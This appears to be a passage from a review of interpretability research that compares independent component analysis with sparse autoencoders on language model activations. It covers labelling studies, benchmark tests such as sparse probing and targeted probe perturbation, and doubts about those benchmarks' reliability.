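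Kurtosis partly measures how local a feature is. Local features are easier to interpret, because a pattern that depends on one word is easy to recognise from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues found a weak correlation between kurtosis and their interpretability score (0.24 in the text of the paper, 0.15 in its table). Liu and Han suggest that locality explains the correlation, though they treat their own result as correlational. Someone who sorts components by kurtosis and reads only the top of the list will mostly see words and spellings, and may conclude that the model represents little else.

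Most components in early layers needed only one token or a short phrase, while later layers had more components that depended on context. The components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

### How many components people could label

Liu and Han estimated how many components are readable by drawing 50 converged components at random from each model. Each component has a positive and a negative end, and expert annotators labelled the end with the strongest example. They read high-scoring passages, proposed a label, and tested it with sentences of their own. For the "after" component, a sentence about going out to play "after" finishing homework scored −22.4, and replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. A component for the language of video games scored 21.5 on tactical advice and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about a dinner.

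The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Most labels described a word, a short phrase or a spelling pattern, but others included Turkish, immigration policy and references to one of two things just mentioned. The published list also gives the excess kurtosis of every component:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
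|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 or more | 140 | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The annotators could seldom label the components closest to Gaussian, which are the most similar to random directions. This suggests that the annotators did not simply find a pattern in everything they saw. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only ten such components and the annotators' software displayed the kurtosis, which could have influenced their judgment.

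A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and scored each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. But the expert saw the original labels before writing the tests, and the scoring seems generous. For example, the expert narrowed one component's label, "Scientific research, Citation", to the full stop after a title in a reference list, yet gave the original label 9 out of 10.

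The main weakness is the lack of a blind control. Liu and Han used random directions only to compare kurtosis and principal components only in a later test of prediction. Nobody labelled either kind of direction without knowing which method had produced it. In the word intrusion tests, people did somewhat better than chance even on the raw coordinates of word2vec, so some random directions would probably receive labels too.

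As controls, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts fixed at random values, or with feature directions that had to stay close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones. The constrained directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, so they could turn up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, so these features were not wholly random. Even so, the small difference in scores shows that a high interpretability score is hard to judge without a baseline.

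The labels are most useful for following a word through the layers. Liu and Han gave the models a paragraph with four uses of "bank". In the static input table, all four necessarily have the same components, which in GPT-2 Small include "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". Liu and Han found the same mixture of meaning and spelling for "king" and "queen" in Qwen's table. In later layers, the first "bank" had components for finance and organisations, while one that followed "sitting on the grassy" had components for water and body movement. The last "bank" was also a riverbank, but its components included financial ones because the words just before it described a bank with accounts and vaults, and the words that made its meaning clear came afterwards.

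### Predicting topics and editing activations

Readable labels don't guarantee that components are useful, so Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, averages each feature over the tokens of a text, picks the k features that best separate two classes (such as world news and other news), and trains a classifier on only those features. For ICA and PCA, each end of a component counts as a separate feature.

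ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a dictionary method that needs less compute, and in one layer of Gemma it did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries. The comparison with PCA is the most useful because, at full size, the two methods differ mainly in their choice of axes. A comparison with random rotations would have shown how much of the advantage over PCA is specific to ICA.

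The editing test, targeted probe perturbation, uses one classifier for each class. It sets the N features most relevant to one class to zero and measures how much that classifier's performance drops compared with the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it as N grew. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's website, attributes this to ICA's limited number of components. With N = 500, the edit uses about a third of the 1,536 component ends in a full fit to GPT-2 Small, but only about 3% of the features in a 16,000-feature SAE.

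Removing one ICA component may change an activation more than removing one SAE feature, so edits to the same number of features may differ in size. Liu and Han report only the number of features, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also measured the size of the edit in an experiment that compared SAEs with PCA.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) raises a more serious problem with the editing test. When Chanin repeated the test on an unchanged Gemma SAE with new random seeds, the average score with 50 features was 0.094. Scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 50 or more features, scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer, so by this test an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

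Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. With ten features removed, the rank correlation between the editing score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones was −0.03. With 500 removed, it rose to 0.60, but the score was negatively correlated with how accurately the SAE detected when features were present. So ICA did best where the benchmark is noisiest and least accurate. Liu and Han cite Chanin's paper and advise against relying on this test alone.

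Sparse probing was much more reliable. Its scores hardly changed between seeds, and they had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. It still doesn't distinguish well between similar SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on it, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. ICA's competitive sparse-probing scores therefore show that its components contain usable information about topics, but not that they match the model's features as well as an SAE's do. Chanin's audit covered only SAEs, so it is unknown how reliable the benchmarks are for ICA.

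### Whether the two methods find the same directions

Liu and Han compared each ICA writing direction with every feature direction of a public SAE for the same layer and kept the highest absolute cosine. Most components had a moderate match. For each model, they give examples of the lowest, middle and highest cosines among the components in the labelling test:

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
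|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

An SAE has so many features that some would partly match an ICA component by chance. The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 to a given direction, and the closest of 16,000 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions about 0.09. The lowest matches are no better than this, but the middle ones are far above it. On the text where an ICA component was strongest, the matching SAE feature was active in all the middle- and highest-cosine examples and inactive in all the lowest-cosine ones.

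An unmatched component can still be meaningful. The GPT-2 component with a cosine of 0.10 responds to the word "water", and the second expert gave its label 8 out of 10. The comparison also measures only how many ICA components have a counterpart among the SAE features, not how many SAE features ICA misses. ICA must miss many of them when the SAE has ten or more times as many features as ICA has components.

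In a sentence about a visit to a bank, a financial ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE features peaked at a single token or a short span. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a quick first look at a layer, to help decide where an SAE is worth training.

Neither ICA nor an SAE returns exactly the same set of features on every run. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. In the repeated ICA runs on fastText vectors, 21% to 39% of components were stable. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because they are based on different data and definitions. Liu and Han did not test how many of their components return from a new random start.

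The evidence also comes from small models, with at most about 2 billion parameters. Liu has since released components for Qwen 3.5 9B, but without a new labelling study. *Future projects*, on the ICA Lens website, proposes fitting ICA to larger models and trying overcomplete ICA, which allows more components than the activations have dimensions. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with SAEs.

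### SAE features as text embeddings

SAEs can also produce readable embeddings of whole texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, then keeps each feature's highest activation over the document's tokens. A language model had already labeled 61,521 of the features, so most dimensions have a description before the analysis begins.

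The team used these embeddings to find differences between collections of text. In a comparison of ten recent models' answers to the same prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models did. Asking a language model to find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences.

Another experiment shows the value of allowing correlated features. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten combined Croatian with emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The researchers found these combinations by looking for pairs of SAE features that occurred together unusually often. A language model that read the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. ICA fitted to the same texts would be poorly suited to this task, because whitening removes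 every correlation between components. The components could still be dependent in their higher moments, but ten texts in a thousand give little data for measuring this.

Other researchers train SAEs directly on the embeddings that search systems use. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses SAE features to explain why a system retrieves particular passages. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does this for medical search and adds a training term that brings a question's features close to those of relevant documents. The resulting features remained useful on collections outside the training data.

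These applications need a large set of features with reusable labels, but ICA can produce at most d components. ICA is easier to apply to a new embedding model or a specialised collection for which nobody has trained an SAE. It doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, and refitting it takes little compute. However, researchers then have to write the labels again, since a new fit can change every component.
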